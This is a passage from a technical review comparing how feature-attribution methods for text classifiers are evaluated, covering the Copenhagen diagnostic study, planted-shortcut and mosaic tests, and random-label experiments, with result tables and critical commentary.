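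*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns, but accepts using them to spot a model that attends to the wrong part of the data when someone knows which part is right. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence to justify attention weights over the sentences of a legal case, then checks the weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and looking for changes in the prediction. A change would show that those sentences matter, but only a comparison with another ranking could show whether they matter most.

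## The Copenhagen diagnostic study of 2020

DeYoung and colleagues compared three methods on one classifier design, so it is unclear whether LIME's lead on the deletion grades would hold for other networks. Atanasova and colleagues, at the University of Copenhagen, varied the method, dataset and architecture in a single experiment and found nearly the opposite, that gradient methods were best for all three architectures and all three datasets. They based this on an average of five measurements, only two of which grade a rationale. The conclusion also depends on how one turns a gradient vector into a single number.

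### Datasets, classifiers and methods

In all three datasets, human annotators marked the words that are evidence for the label. In e-SNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The second dataset is the set of film reviews that ERASER also uses. They appear as "IMDB" in the study's tables, but they are not the IMDB collection that Jain and Wallace used. The third dataset consists of tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral.

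The classifiers are a CNN (convolutional neural network), an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, and BERT. The CNN slides filters over windows of a few neighbouring words and keeps the strongest response of each filter. The table gives the size of each test set and each classifier's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on the individual labels.

| Dataset | Test texts | Tokens per text | Tokens marked | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
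|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 9,824 | 27.4 | 5.3 | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.793 |
| Film reviews | 199 | 834.9 | 56.2 | 0.856 | 0.773 | 0.567 |
| Tweets | 2,748 | 20.5 | 10.0 | 0.781 | 0.730 | 0.727 |

Each F1 is an average over five copies of the classifier, trained from different random seeds. Atanasova and colleagues also kept five untrained copies of each classifier with random weights for comparison.

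The LSTM learned very little on film reviews, scoring 0.567 where flipping a coin would score about 0.5. Atanasova and colleagues put this down to the length of the reviews. The coin-flip figure assumes two equally common labels. The paper lists three labels for this dataset, but untrained BERT scores 0.333, which is what a classifier gets by always guessing the same label when there are two. With three, the figure would be 0.167, as it is on e-SNLI.

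The study covers six methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, occlusion, Shapley value sampling and LIME. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that lets only non-negative gradients back through the ReLU functions found in many networks, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with 0. The three gradient methods each have a mean and an L2 version, so there are nine sets of scores, plus random scores as a baseline. The study leaves out attention and integrated gradients, so "gradient methods" here means methods that use the slope at the input itself.

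### The five properties

*Human agreement* is the mean average precision between a method's ranking and the annotators' marks. The method explains the correct label, even where the classifier predicted another one. This makes little difference for an accurate classifier, but a large share of the LSTM's rationales on film reviews explain a label it did not predict.

*Faithfulness* is the area under the curve from the masking test described earlier, which masks the highest-scored tokens first. Atanasova and colleagues' formula takes the area under the *fall* in performance, which would be larger for better methods. But lower scores are better in their published results, so the figures must be areas under the performance that remains. That area is small when a method ranks the important words first, because masking them makes F1 drop sharply early.

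Unlike comprehensiveness, this grade depends on the correct label. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels a review negative because of the word "dull", and the method correctly identifies "dull" as the reason. Masking the word may flip the prediction to positive, which raises F1 and counts against the method. Such cases are more common when a classifier makes more mistakes.

*Confidence indication* measures how well the word scores predict the classifier's confidence. For each text, one takes the scores for the predicted label and subtracts the scores for the other label, token by token, and adds up the differences:

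$$\text{SD} = \sum_{j}\bigl(s_{j}^{\text{predicted}} - s_{j}^{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

With three labels there are two sets of differences, and their maximum, minimum and average replace the single difference. A logistic regression then predicts the classifier's probability from these values, and its average error is the score. BERT is almost always very confident, so a regression could do well by guessing the average probability every time. Atanasova and colleagues therefore also report a version that repeats training examples with rarer confidence levels until all levels are equally common. The errors below are from that balanced version.

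*Rationale consistency* asks whether two networks that process a text similarly also get similar explanations. For a pair of networks $s$ and $p$ with the same architecture, one measures how far apart their internal activations are on a text and how far apart their word scores are, and computes the rank correlation between the two distances over the test set:

$$\rho\Bigl(\bigl|M_s(x_i)-M_p(x_i)\bigr|,\ \bigl|\omega_s(x_i)-\omega_p(x_i)\bigr|\Bigr)$$

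Here $M(x_i)$ is the activations, averaged over layers and neurons, $\omega(x_i)$ is the word scores, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The study includes untrained networks so that some pairs of networks differ widely. Atanasova and colleagues compare activations rather than predictions because two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways. However, two networks could also have the same average activations while relying on different words.

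*Dataset consistency* applies the same idea to pairs of texts within one network, using 2,000 pairs with the highest word overlap and 2,000 others.

### The averaged scores

Atanasova and colleagues rescale each of the five properties to run from 0 to 1 and average them. The next table gives the averages for the main versions, with the best score of all nine in bold for each pair of classifier and dataset.

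| Classifier, dataset | Random | LIME | Shapley sampling | Occlusion | Gradient, L2 | Gradient × input, L2 | Guided backprop., L2 | Gradient × input, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.201 | **0.809** | 0.479 | 0.523 | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.364 |
| BERT, reviews | 0.517 | 0.604 | 0.481 | 0.323 | **0.687** | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.432 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.185 | 0.553 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.696 | **0.754** | 0.685 | 0.307 |
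| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.209 | 0.571 | 0.460 | 0.554 | 0.875 | **0.881** | 0.875 | 0.576 |
| CNN, reviews | 0.468 | 0.572 | 0.648 | 0.411 | **0.796** | 0.759 | 0.788 | 0.662 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.384 | **0.681** | 0.630 | 0.594 | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.628 | 0.613 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.166 | 0.759 | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.800 | **0.820** | 0.805 | 0.432 |
| LSTM, reviews | 0.343 | 0.233 | 0.605 | 0.589 | 0.583 | **0.685** | 0.660 | 0.481 |
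| LSTM, tweets | 0.225 | 0.630 | 0.526 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.693 | **0.720** | 0.441 |

Gradient methods with L2 aggregation lead in seven of the nine pairs of dataset and model. LIME leads in the other two, and a gradient method is second in both, 0.013 behind on e-SNLI with BERT and 0.045 behind on tweets with the CNN.

On film reviews, random scores surprisingly beat some attribution methods. With BERT, random scores get 0.517, ahead of Shapley sampling (0.481) and occlusion (0.323). Occlusion is also below random with the CNN, and LIME is below random with the LSTM. The high random baseline suggests that the five properties are a poor way to distinguish good scores from bad ones on long texts, at least with 199 test reviews.

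The rescaling also enlarges some very small differences. With the LSTM on film reviews, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient (both L2) score almost the same on human agreement (0.109 and 0.108), faithfulness (35.87 and 36.22), confidence error (0.204 and 0.206) and rationale consistency (0.139 and 0.132). On dataset consistency, both correlations are negative and guided backpropagation's is further from 1 (−0.214 against −0.168), yet its average over the rescaled measures is 0.077 higher. Atanasova and colleagues do not give the formula for the rescaling, and their table of averages does not show the spread over seeds. I would not read much into gaps smaller than about 0.1 in that table.

 

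### Mean or L2 norm

The claim that gradient methods are best needs qualifying, because two of the three perform poorly in their mean versions. The published scores, averaged over all nine pairs, are as follows.

| Method | Mean version | L2 version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.708 | 0.728 |
| Gradient × input | 0.479 | 0.744 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.404 | 0.735 |

On the same scale, LIME scores 0.601, Shapley sampling 0.567, occlusion 0.538 and random scores 0.300. Switching gradient times input from the L2 norm to the mean lowers its score by 0.265, a larger drop than the 0.143 from replacing the L2 version with LIME. With the mean, gradient times input and guided backpropagation fall below all three methods that remove words. On e-SNLI with BERT, gradient times input drops from 0.796 to 0.364. A user who picked gradient times input from the list of "best" methods and averaged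 the components would get one of the worst explanations in the study.

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that a mean over so many values smooths out the differences between tokens, while the L2 norm amplifies large values. The plain gradient doesn't fit this explanation, since its mean version does almost as well as its L2 version, with differences of at most 0.001 on human agreement in all nine pairs and less than 0.6 points on faithfulness. A true mean over hundreds of positive and negative components would hardly track the vector's length that closely. Most likely, the software took the absolute value of each gradient component before averaging, though the paper mentions no such step. If so, the mean does worse in the other two methods because positive and negative components cancel, as in the earlier example of (3, −3) and (1, 1), and not because of averaging itself.

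### Faithfulness and human agreement on their own

For someone who wants rationales, these two properties matter more than the average. The table gives the raw scores for BERT.

| Method | Agreement, e-SNLI | Agreement, reviews | Agreement, tweets | Faithfulness, e-SNLI | Faithfulness, reviews | Faithfulness, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | (higher is better) | | | (lower is better) | | |
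| Random | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.615 | 0.188 | 0.726 | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |

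The results for individual pairs of classifier and dataset favor gradient methods more strongly than the averages do. A gradient method has the best faithfulness score in all nine pairs and the best human agreement in eight. The exception is the CNN on film reviews, where LIME scores 0.125 for human agreement and gradient times input scores 0.121, a difference smaller than the spread across random seeds.

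On e-SNLI and tweets, the lead in faithfulness is large and the spread over seeds is small, about 2 to 3 points for the gradient methods. On film reviews with BERT, the best method beats random order by 0.2 points, with a spread of 9 points. The CNN's results are similar. The study does not show that any method finds the words that matter in a long review for either of the two classifiers that can classify reviews. Part of the reason may be that BERT takes at most 512 tokens, which cuts off the end of an average review.

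Shapley sampling's faithfulness score with BERT on e-SNLI also looks like a copying error, because it is identical to the random baseline, including the standard deviation (56.05 ± 0.71). The table has only one random row for all three architectures, so "worse than random" is a rough comparison for at least two of them.

Annotators marked about 19% of the tokens in e-SNLI, 7% in the reviews and 49% in the tweets, so the chance baseline for human agreement differs widely between the datasets. A score of 0.774 on tweets is therefore a smaller improvement over chance than 0.624 on e-SNLI.

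The comparison with untrained networks is more worrying. With BERT on e-SNLI, the plain gradient's agreement is 0.255 before training and 0.615 after, so it depends on what the network learned. With the LSTM, the figures are 0.410 and 0.502, and on film reviews they are 0.106 and 0.108. In those cases, most of the agreement above chance exists before training, so it can't be evidence about the classifier's reasons.

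The result on e-SNLI conflicts with ERASER's, where LIME was far ahead of the gradient on both deletion metrics. The two studies used different classifiers and metrics, and they may also have given LIME different numbers of altered texts per explanation. Atanasova and colleagues report that, with BERT, LIME needed more than 100 times as much computation on tweets as on e-SNLI, although the tweets are shorter. The number of altered texts must therefore have differed greatly between the two datasets, but the paper doesn't give it. LIME was also much closer to the gradients on tweets (42.17 against 37.04) than on e-SNLI (48.14 against 37.05, with a spread of 10.8 over seeds). Too few samples might explain some of LIME's deficit on e-SNLI, but two datasets aren't enough to tell.

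Gradients take less computation in any case. For BERT on film reviews, occlusion took about 120 times as much as a plain gradient, LIME about 750 times and Shapley sampling about 4,500 times.

### Differences between architectures

Atanasova and colleagues report that the CNN has the best faithfulness scores for seven of the nine methods, and suggest that explanations work better on small, simple networks than on large ones. Their detailed results only partly support this, since the CNN has the lowest area for six of the nine methods on e-SNLI, four on tweets and none on film reviews, where the LSTM has the lowest area for all nine.

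The LSTM's good scores on reviews are mostly due to its low starting F1. A lower area under the F1 curve is better, but the area depends on where the curve starts. If a classifier's F1 dropped to the constant-guess level of 0.333 as soon as 10% of the words were masked, the area would be about 34.5 for the LSTM and 35.9 for BERT. If masking had no effect, it would be 56.7 for the LSTM and 85.6 for BERT. The LSTM's gradient scores of about 36 look better than BERT's 49, but the LSTM had much less F1 to lose. The same problem affects the CNN on e-SNLI to a lesser degree, since it starts at 0.768 and BERT at 0.892.

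Some of the fall in F1 may also come from the masks themselves, which may affect the three architectures differently.

Human agreement is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on masking. Atanasova and colleagues found it always lower for the CNN and the LSTM than for BERT, and took this as a sign that more accurate models agree more with people. The best scores fit this pattern on reviews and on e-SNLI (0.624 for BERT, 0.600 for the CNN, 0.511 for the LSTM). On tweets, however, the CNN's best score is 0.816 and BERT's is 0.774, although BERT is the better classifier. The CNN also has higher agreement than the LSTM on e-SNLI despite a lower F1, as Atanasova and colleagues note. Accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to human agreement. Human agreement is not a reliable guide to faithfulness either, since they found that models which scored high on one often did not score high on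 the other.

### Where the methods that remove words win

The ranking reverses for confidence indication. With BERT on e-SNLI, the error is 0.136 for LIME, 0.158 for Shapley sampling, 0.224 for occlusion and about 0.26 for the gradient methods with the L2 norm, against 0.276 for random scores. Shapley sampling has a lower error than every L2 gradient method in all nine pairs of model and dataset.

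Atanasova and colleagues expected this, since these methods compute their scores from changes in the classifier's confidence. For Shapley values, the link is nearly an identity. In the dull-and-lifeless example, the scores for "negative" add up to 0.4, the rise in confidence from 0.5 to 0.9, and the scores for "positive" add up to −0.4, so the distance is 0.8. For a review with neither word, the scores and the distance are 0, and the confidence is 0.5. In both cases, confidence is exactly 0.5 plus half the distance. The property favors methods whose scores are complete, as Shapley values are by definition, so a good result on it is weak evidence that the *individual* words have the right scores.

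The L2 norm has the opposite problem. With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient for "positive" is the gradient for "negative" with the sign reversed. Both gradients therefore have the same norm, and the distance between the norms is 0 for every text, whatever the model's confidence. This holds exactly only when the method explains probabilities rather than raw scores, but it fits the results for the CNN on film reviews, where the L2 methods have an error of about 0.16, the same as random scores. The mean version of gradient times input, which keeps the sign, has the lowest error there, 0.071. A CNN of this kind is built from piecewise linear functions, so its gradient times input, added up over the tokens, equals the raw score of the class apart from the network's bias terms. With BERT, however, the mean version scores worse than random order on faithfulness for both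 e-SNLI and film reviews, so a user has to decide whether faithfulness or indicating confidence matters more.

No method is clearly best on rationale consistency. LIME scores highest with BERT on e-SNLI (0.519, against 0.311 for gradient times input with L2), and the plain gradient with L2 scores highest with the CNN (0.819). Atanasova and colleagues write that occlusion is best for the LSTM on all tasks, but their table supports this only for film reviews. LIME is slightly ahead of it on e-SNLI (0.700 against 0.697), and the plain gradient is well ahead on tweets (0.667 against 0.454). Random scores should have a correlation near 0, but they reach 0.426 with the CNN on film reviews, so something other than the explanations must produce the correlation, perhaps the varying length of the reviews.

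Dataset consistency depends even more on the architecture. On e-SNLI, the L2 gradient methods score about 0.39 with the CNN, while LIME and Shapley sampling score near 0. With the LSTM, LIME and Shapley sampling score about 0.40, while the L2 gradient methods score only 0.16 to 0.18.

These properties explain why LIME ranks first twice in the averaged table. On e-SNLI with BERT, it scores worse than the L2 gradient methods on human agreement and faithfulness but makes up for it on confidence and rationale consistency. On tweets with the CNN, it has the best average and the highest rationale consistency (0.730), but its faithfulness score of 65.78 is the worst of all nine versions and worse than the random baseline of 56.45.

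Users need not average the properties, and Atanasova (2022) later used them separately in her doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*. One chapter reprints the 2020 study, and the next uses faithfulness, confidence indication and a form of dataset consistency as additional training signals for a model that selects sentences to explain its own predictions.

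## Tests on artificial data where the right answer is known

Deletion scores and human annotations are substitutes for knowing a classifier's real reasons. Researchers can build in those reasons by controlling the training data. If they plant a token that determines the label, and the classifier can't do well without it, a good attribution method should rank that token first. If they train a classifier on texts with random labels, no word or position deserves more credit than any other, so a consistent preference in the rankings must come from something other than the data.

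The "right answer" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or those that influence the model's prediction, and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the two. If a classifier ignores a planted token and uses the rest of the text, a ranking that puts the token last is right about the classifier. A planted cue therefore tests faithfulness only if the experimenter first shows that the classifier uses it. Sarpong and Commey consider this kind of test important because it shows what the model relies on.

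### Showing that the classifier uses the cue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that a classifier may not use a cue even if the cue always matches the label. In an earlier image benchmark where the background always matched the animal, they found that a classifier could reach high accuracy from the animal alone. They therefore first make the original evidence less predictive of the label. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. They then add the cue according to the new label.

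At $r = 0.5$ the original text or image carries no information about the label, so a classifier that ignores the cue can only guess. By guessing, it has about a 3% chance of scoring 60% or more on 100 test texts, and less than one chance in a billion on 1,000. A classifier that scores near 100% must be using the cue.

A classifier can also use the absence of a cue as evidence. If a planted token appears in every negative review and no positive ones, the classifier can predict "positive" because the token is missing, and highlighting words in the review would not show this. Zhou and colleagues handle this problem in images by counting attribution as correct anywhere a cue could have appeared. That is harder in text, where an inserted token has no fixed position.

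### Planted shortcuts in BERT and an LSTM

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied the idea to text classifiers. They used three datasets with two classes each: SST2 (short film-review sentences), IMDB (reviews about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, such as #0 and #1, and planted three kinds of shortcut:

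- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have this meaning only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

To make a synthetic example, they took a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule. For example, "a dull and lifeless film" could become "a dull #1 and lifeless film" with the label "positive". The synthetic examples made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone indicated the label.

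They then trained classifiers of the same design on either the mixed or the original data and compared them on a test set in which every text contained the shortcut. The classifiers trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7%, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, so the high score depended on the planted tokens. Training on mixed data lowered accuracy on the original test texts by at most 0.6 points, so those classifiers had still learned the ordinary task.

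The accuracy check is weaker for two-token shortcuts than for one-token shortcuts. Every text in the token-in-context test contains the context token, so a classifier that used only #0 or #1 would also score 100%. The unchanged labels on ordinary texts discourage this in training, but the accuracy test wouldn't detect it. If a classifier did learn to rely only on #0 or #1, a ranking with the context token far down the list would be faithful but would still lose half its score.

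The main metric is precision at $k$, the share of the $k$ highest-scored tokens that are planted, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The other metric, mean rank, is how far down the list one must go to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a two-token shortcut first and the other 40th, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 40.

Bastings and colleagues tested plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, each in several versions, on BERT and a bidirectional LSTM. The table shows the precision of selected versions, averaged over the three datasets.

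| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
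| Integrated gradients, special-token baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The special-token baseline is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM. Both versions of integrated gradients in the table use 100 steps to explain the raw class score. LIME replaces words with the unknown-word token.

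On BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient is clearly the best method, and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) does equally well. The L2 norm's lowest precision across the nine tasks is 0.87, for the token in context on the long IMDB reviews, and it usually ranks both planted tokens in the top two. On the LSTM, the L2 norm finds a single planted token in SST2 and IMDB but has a precision of only 0.37 on the toxicity data, and with two-token shortcuts it usually finds only one of the two. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME all do better there. No method does well on the LSTM for the token in context on IMDB, where the best precision is 0.73.

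Random scores had a precision of at most 0.10 on the LSTM, so even the weak methods did better than chance. All these figures come from one trained classifier per task and one run, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between 0.95 and 0.42 on BERT is large enough to take seriously.

### The settings that decide the result

The planted-token results support the suspicion that the Copenhagen study used absolute values in its "mean" for the plain gradient. The L1 norm, which ranks tokens in the same order as the mean absolute value, matches the L2 norm on BERT, while the signed mean fails. Bastings and colleagues report that Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) chose the mean, citing the Copenhagen study, and found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

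BERT's design offers an explanation that Bastings and colleagues don't give. Before its first layer, BERT normalises each token's embedding, with position information added, by subtracting the mean of the components and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding the same number to every component therefore doesn't change the output, so the components of the gradient with respect to the embedding have a mean of zero for every token, whatever the classifier has learned.

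Multiplying the embedding by a positive constant does not change the output either, so gradient times input is also zero, apart from tiny numerical errors. These errors are probably larger for tokens with large gradients, but their sign is arbitrary, so an important token can land at either end of the ranking. This fits the signed mean's precision of about 0.4 and its mean rank near the middle.

It would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline have exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tasks. Every point on the line from zero to the embedding becomes the same vector after normalisation, so the extra steps add no information. The mask token is a better baseline because points on the line from it to the embedding differ after normalisation. With the padding token, precision on SST2's ordered pairs falls from 0.71 to 0.14. Raising the number of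 steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference with any baseline.

Whether a method explains the raw score or the probability matters only for integrated gradients. With the mask baseline, its precision for a single token in the toxicity data is 0.69 for the raw score and 0.27 for the probability. LIME's precision on the same task with BERT rises with the number of altered texts, from 0.67 with 100 to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. This makes it more plausible that LIME's deficit in the Copenhagen study was partly due to too few altered texts.

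### Texts stitched together from different classes

Planting a token requires retraining the classifier. Experimenters can avoid this by joining texts from different classes, so that they know which part should hold the evidence. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled sentences from newsgroup posts and Yelp reviews and joined them ten at a time. A method scored a hit if the word it ranked highest came from a document of the class the classifier predicted.

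The L2 gradient did poorly on recurrent networks. With an LSTM on newsgroup posts, it scored 0.25 when computed from the raw class score, while picking a random word scored 0.22. The best methods were LIMSSE, LRP and DeepLIFT. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that samples short runs of words, and the other two pass the class score back through the network layer by layer. Poerner and colleagues admit that a positive review may contain negative sentences, so they trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute scores.

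Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, developed the idea into a score that uses every word. They call the joined text a mosaic. Half of its sentences come from the class that the method has to explain and half from other classes, in random order, with a separator token between them. They use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly on their own. Positive scores should fall in the target sentences and negative scores in the others. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive scores and $N$ the combined size of the negative ones, after dividing each sentence's scores by its length:

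$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{target}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{other}}}$$

Suppose the mosaic joins "a dull and lifeless film" and "a warm and funny film", and the method explains the label "negative". If "dull" and "lifeless" get 0.2 each, "warm" gets −0.3 and the second "film" wrongly gets 0.1, then 0.7 of the total absolute attribution of 0.8 has the correct sign, and the method scores 0.875. Random attributions score about 0.5.

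Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Each mosaic combined four sentences from SST-2, four tweets labelled with one of six emotions, or two IMDB reviews. To check that the score depends on what the classifier has learned, they also tested a network with random weights. With integrated gradients on SST-2, the average score was 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for the random one.

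| Method | SST-2 | Emotion tweets | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.830 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Integrated gradients are best overall, but LIME is ahead on IMDB, and the gap on SST-2 is small. Mariotti and colleagues chose the unknown-word token as the baseline for integrated gradients because it had the highest TextFocus scores among five candidates. That gives the method a slight advantage, though it did quite well with all five.

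The result for gradients is consistent with the one from planted tokens, since Mariotti and colleagues use the signed mean of the gradient, which fails in both experiments. The score would penalise the L2 norm anyway, because an unsigned method gets about 0.5 if both sentences influence the prediction equally.

TextFocus is also an easier test than the one Bastings and colleagues used, because a method can do well by giving the right sentence a high score without finding the right words in it. That may be why integrated gradients do so much better on TextFocus than in the tests on BERT. DeepLIFT was among the most consistent methods in Poerner and colleagues' tests on recurrent and convolutional networks but was near chance on DistilBERT. The two studies also used different implementations of DeepLIFT, so the cause of the difference isn't clear.

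Mosaics also have no correct label, and DistilBERT's training data for the task contained nothing like them. Mariotti and colleagues found that a word's importance within its sentence changed little when they repeated the sentence at different places in a mosaic. This makes an effect of position unlikely, but a mosaic of one repeated sentence doesn't test how sentences from opposing classes affect each other.

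### Classifiers with nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, instead removed the signal by building three datasets of 20-token sequences with random labels. One mixes "table", "the" and full stops, another has only full stops and commas, and the third has punctuation marks in random order, each used once. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a larger network from 2024, on each dataset with ten random seeds. The F1 scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.55, about the level of random guessing.

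For each method, the researchers recorded the highest-scoring token in every test text and counted how often it fell at each position and on each type of token. They compared these counts with an even spread using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for no preference and at most 1. A method that always picked the first of the 20 tokens would score about 0.92. The table gives the distances for ModernBERT.

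| Training texts | Preference | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stops | position | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| | token type | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Full stops and commas | position | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| | token type | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Unique punctuation | position | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| | token type | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient mostly selected tokens near the start of the text, but it selected the two marks about equally often. Integrated gradients selected tokens more evenly across positions and selected full stops more often than commas. This preference was mild, since a distance of 0.10 corresponds to choosing one mark about 62% of the time. On sequences of unique punctuation marks, the plain gradient selected tokens almost evenly across positions but selected certain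 marks much more often than others.

"Integrated gradients" here means the average gradient along the path, not multiplied by the change in the embedding. Kamp and colleagues treat the multiplied version as a separate method, and its preferences for token types on ModernBERT are as strong or stronger (0.21, 0.11 and 0.21). They do not report how they reduced the plain gradient to one number, so the result could apply to either the mean or the L2 version.

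Kamp and colleagues then computed sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the top token on the unique-punctuation data. Every score was within 0.07 of zero, for all six methods and both networks. The plain gradient had the strongest preferences, for position with BERT and for token type with ModernBERT, yet it scored 0.00 on both measures. A classifier that has learned nothing gives about the same probability for any text, so deleting words has little effect whichever method chose them. They suggest using the two scores to check the classifier instead, since scores near zero correctly indicate that it found no pattern to exploit.

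Kamp and colleagues conclude that the preferences come from the methods, not the networks, but the evidence for this is incomplete. Random labels guarantee that the data hold no signal, but a network fitted to noise still computes some function. That function could respond more strongly to the first token, and a faithful method would reflect this. The methods disagreed on the same networks, so the networks can't account for all of the preferences, but methods that measure different properties of a function can disagree without any of them being wrong. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method furthest from the others was the furthest from an even spread in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for token type, but being in the minority is only weak evidence of error.

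### From planted tokens to ordinary text

For BERT, the results on planted tokens agree with those on real text. The L2 gradient finds planted shortcuts best, and L2 versions of gradient methods clearly led on e-SNLI and tweets in the Copenhagen study. For the LSTM, however, gradient times input with the sign kept beats the L2 gradient by a wide margin on planted shortcuts, but it was far behind the L2 versions in the Copenhagen study's averages.

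A method that finds one planted token may still fail when there are two. On the LSTM, gradient times input has a precision of 1.00 for a single token on all three datasets, but 0.35 for the token in context on IMDB. Bastings and colleagues therefore warn against judging a method by single-token tests.

Planted tokens are also easier to find than ordinary evidence, because each is an invented symbol with one fixed meaning and nothing else in the text can replace it. None of the three shortcuts contains a spare cue, such as the second adjective in "a dull and lifeless film", so the test cannot show how well a method handles redundancy, though the logic-gate triggers that researchers planted in large language models in 2026 combine cues in other ways. Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues mention IMDB classifiers that largely ignore the review when it contains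 a rating such as "7 / 10", and a method that finds ordered pairs has a fair chance of exposing this shortcut.

Kamp and colleagues found weaker preferences when the classifier had something to learn. They trained BERT and ModernBERT to detect statements about causes on groups of three sentences in all six possible orders, and both reached an F1 above 0.98. Each sentence appears equally often in each place, so the top token should fall equally often in each place. On texts without causal statements, ModernBERT's distances from an even spread were only 0.01 to 0.03, while BERT's top tokens fell slightly more often in the last sentence. These distances are not directly comparable with those on artificial data, which had 20 places instead of three. The methods still differed in the words they picked. LIME on BERT mostly picked causal verbs such as "increases", while integrated gradients on ModernBERT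 also picked punctuation and determiners.

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, put a known cue into ordinary sentences without inventing any tokens. They rewrote 1,610 sentences from plot summaries in male, female and non-binary versions, so that "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt", and trained BERT to tell the versions apart. Only the altered words can predict the label. How well the attribution methods picked out those words depended on how many of BERT's layers were retrained, and retraining the embeddings helped in particular. *GECOBench* scores the methods against the altered words, not against what each network relies on, so a low score could come from the method or from a network that still uses gender associations from its earlier training.

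## Removing words from a model that has learned to expect gaps

Outside tests with planted cues, most comparisons of attribution methods rely on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which both require running the classifier on texts with words removed. An ordinary classifier is trained only on complete texts, so its training doesn't determine how it should respond to these incomplete ones, which researchers call out-of-distribution. Suppose it gives "a dull and lifeless film" a probability of 0.9 for "negative" and gives "a and film" only 0.5. The drop may come from the loss of the two adjectives or from the broken sentence itself, and the objection to both measures is that they mix these two causes.

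A random baseline only partly addresses the objection. It includes the average effect of unfamiliar input, because random deletions also produce broken texts. But a method that removes articles and verbs may break a sentence more than one that removes adjectives, and the baseline cannot correct for that difference.

### What is wrong with an unfamiliar input

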